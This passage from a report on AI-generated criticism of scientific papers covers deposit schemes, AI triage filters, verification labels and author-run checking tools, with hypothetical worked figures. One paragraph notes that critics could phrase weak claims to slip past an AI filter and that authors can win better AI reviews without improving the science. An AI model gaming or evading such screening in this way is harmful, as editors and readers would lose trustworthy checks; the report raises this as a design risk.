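Some wrong comments will still get through, and the site will usually keep them up even if the authors answer convincingly. Authors must reply under their own names from an account with a plausible institutional email address, while the critic can stay anonymous. A prominent note that the authors have answered, or that the commenter has withdrawn the claim, would help readers while keeping the discussion up.

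### Fees and deposits

Sending another AI critique costs almost nothing, so a small price could have a large effect. Farooq and Iqbal propose something similar for ordinary peer review. Researchers would earn credits by writing good reviews and spend them to submit papers. The price would change each month:

new price = old price + *γ* × (submissions − review capacity)

Here *γ* controls how quickly the price adjusts, and the organisers set a minimum and maximum price. If a paper costs 10 credits, *γ* is 0.01, and there are 1,200 submissions but only enough reviewers for 1,000, the next price is 12 credits. Newcomers would start with some credits, and people returning from career breaks could get waivers. Farooq and Iqbal have not tested the system in practice, and they warn that it could disadvantage researchers with fewer opportunities.

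Journals could adapt the idea by asking critics for a deposit and returning it if the criticism proves reasonable. Suppose the deposit is $20 per claim and the sender has the 2,200 flags from the invented example near the start of this report, where 300 are right. To keep the arithmetic simple, the journal returns the deposit only for correct claims.

| Sender | Deposits paid | Deposits lost |
|---|---|---|
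| Student with one claim that is 80% likely to be right | $20 | $4 on average |
| Bulk sender who submits all 2,200 flags | $44,000 | $38,000 |
| The same sender after checking, with only the 300 real errors | $6,000 | $0 |

The bulk sender loses about $127 for each real error and would continue only if each error was worth more than that. Checking the flags first would save $38,000. But the deposit wouldn't compensate the people who do the checking. If an expert spends three hours on a false claim, $20 is less than $7 an hour.

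A student may still be unable to spare $20 or make an international payment. Free first submissions would help, but a bulk sender could claim them under many names unless the journal checked identities. Those checks would reveal anonymous critics to the editor. If the journal kept forfeited money, it would also have a financial reason to reject criticism, so it should give that money to the reviewers or a charity.

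Refund decisions would also cause disputes, since even specialists often disagree about which AI criticisms are wrong. A careful critic could lose the deposit because a stricter judge reviewed the criticism. It would be fairer to refund the deposit for any specific, properly supported claim, even one that turns out to be wrong.

A deposit scheme can't charge for emails or for audits on the sender's own website. If journals made formal criticism expensive, some senders would use those free routes instead. Bolnick says that journal editors already have to pay to reply to comments on PubPeer.

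### AI triage and labels for verified claims

A journal could also use AI to sort the criticism it receives. The safest tasks are mechanical, such as finding the quoted passage, looking up a reference or repeating a calculation. A model could then rank the remaining claims by how much they would matter if true, and an editor would decide what to do with them.

The system that Farooq and Iqbal propose for checking reviews could be a starting point. A language model picks out each claim in a review and compares it with the paper, and people check a random 10% of the model's decisions. Farooq and Iqbal want the process to add less than five minutes per review.

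In a hypothetical example, a journal receives 1,000 critiques, of which 100 are right. Such a filter might pass 90 of the correct critiques and 180 of the 900 wrong ones, so editors would see 270, a third of them right instead of a tenth. If the editors also checked a random 10% of the 730 rejected critiques, they would review 343 in total instead of all 1,000. At an hour each, that would save 657 hours.

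It also rejects ten correct criticisms, and the random sample would find only one of them on average. Sampling can show the journal that its filter makes mistakes, but it won't help most of the people affected. Critics would need a quick way to appeal to a person, especially when the filter rejected their criticism for a reason other than a missing passage or a false reference.

A filter may also make the same mistakes as the sender if both use the same model. Senders could learn to phrase weak claims to get past the filter, much as authors can get better AI reviews by rewriting a paper without improving the science. Using a different model for the filter helps, but no model should be able to reject a serious claim by itself.

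Labels would help with public audits, which no editor screens. Each claim could carry one of four labels: reported by AI, checked by the sender, confirmed by an independent expert, or accepted by the authors. A fifth could mark claims that the authors or another expert dispute. Readers of the Saez and Zucman audit would then have seen how many of its 2,035 problems a person had confirmed.

A label must also specify what someone checked. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that even when a computer has verified every step of a mathematical proof, someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original claim. Similarly, a label of "calculation confirmed" would not mean that the calculation matters to a paper's conclusion.

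Labels could be unfair to critics whose correct claims wait months for an expert to check them, since readers may assume that "unconfirmed" means "wrong". Readers would also have little reason to trust the higher labels if auditors could award them to themselves. Naming the checker or linking to the evidence would let readers judge the claim, and an anonymous critic could still earn a label if someone else checked the claim and signed their name.

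### Checks that authors run themselves

Authors can avoid some unwanted criticism by checking a paper before they publish it. Metacheck, developed by Lisa DeBruine, Daniël Lakens and colleagues, is a collection of automated checks. It can look for retracted references, p-values that aren't reported exactly, or missing details in a calculation of how many participants a study needs. It can also include existing tools such as statcheck, which some psychology journals already use before publication.

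According to the team's description from Scienceverse, developers start building each check without a language model, and any later use of AI must be minimal, optional and based on open-source tools that protect privacy. Where possible, they test checks on papers that people have already coded by hand and publish the error rates.

Metacheck's developers tolerate more errors when an author or editor checks one paper than when a researcher runs the tool on hundreds. Someone checking one paper can look at each flag and ignore the bad ones, but there may be nobody looking at the individual flags in a large batch.

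In one demonstration, the developers checked the references of 250 articles from *Psychological Science*. The tool flagged four articles, one for citing a retracted paper and three for citing papers with corrections. An accurate flag doesn't always mean there is a mistake, since an author may cite a retracted paper to discuss its retraction. The author would already know why the paper was cited, but anyone else would have to read the passage to find out.

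OpenAIReview gives broader feedback. It reads a paper in order and keeps a running summary of the claims, definitions and equations, which helps it detect later sections that contradict earlier ones. Researchers can inspect its prompts and adapt them to their field. The University of Chicago, where Chenhao Tan's group built it, says a review costs less than a cup of coffee.

The university also reports that the tool reached "87% location coverage" of the issues flagged by comparable tools. This measures how often it pointed to the same places in a paper as they did, not how often its criticisms were right. Its reviews can be long, but an author who asked for one can stop after the first five criticisms.

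Tan intends the tool to help authors, not to decide which papers to accept, because originality and importance still require human judgement. Requiring a clean AI report would be a mistake for journals, because authors might make pointless changes to get one, and editors who saw one might be too quick to dismiss a later critic who had found something the tool missed.
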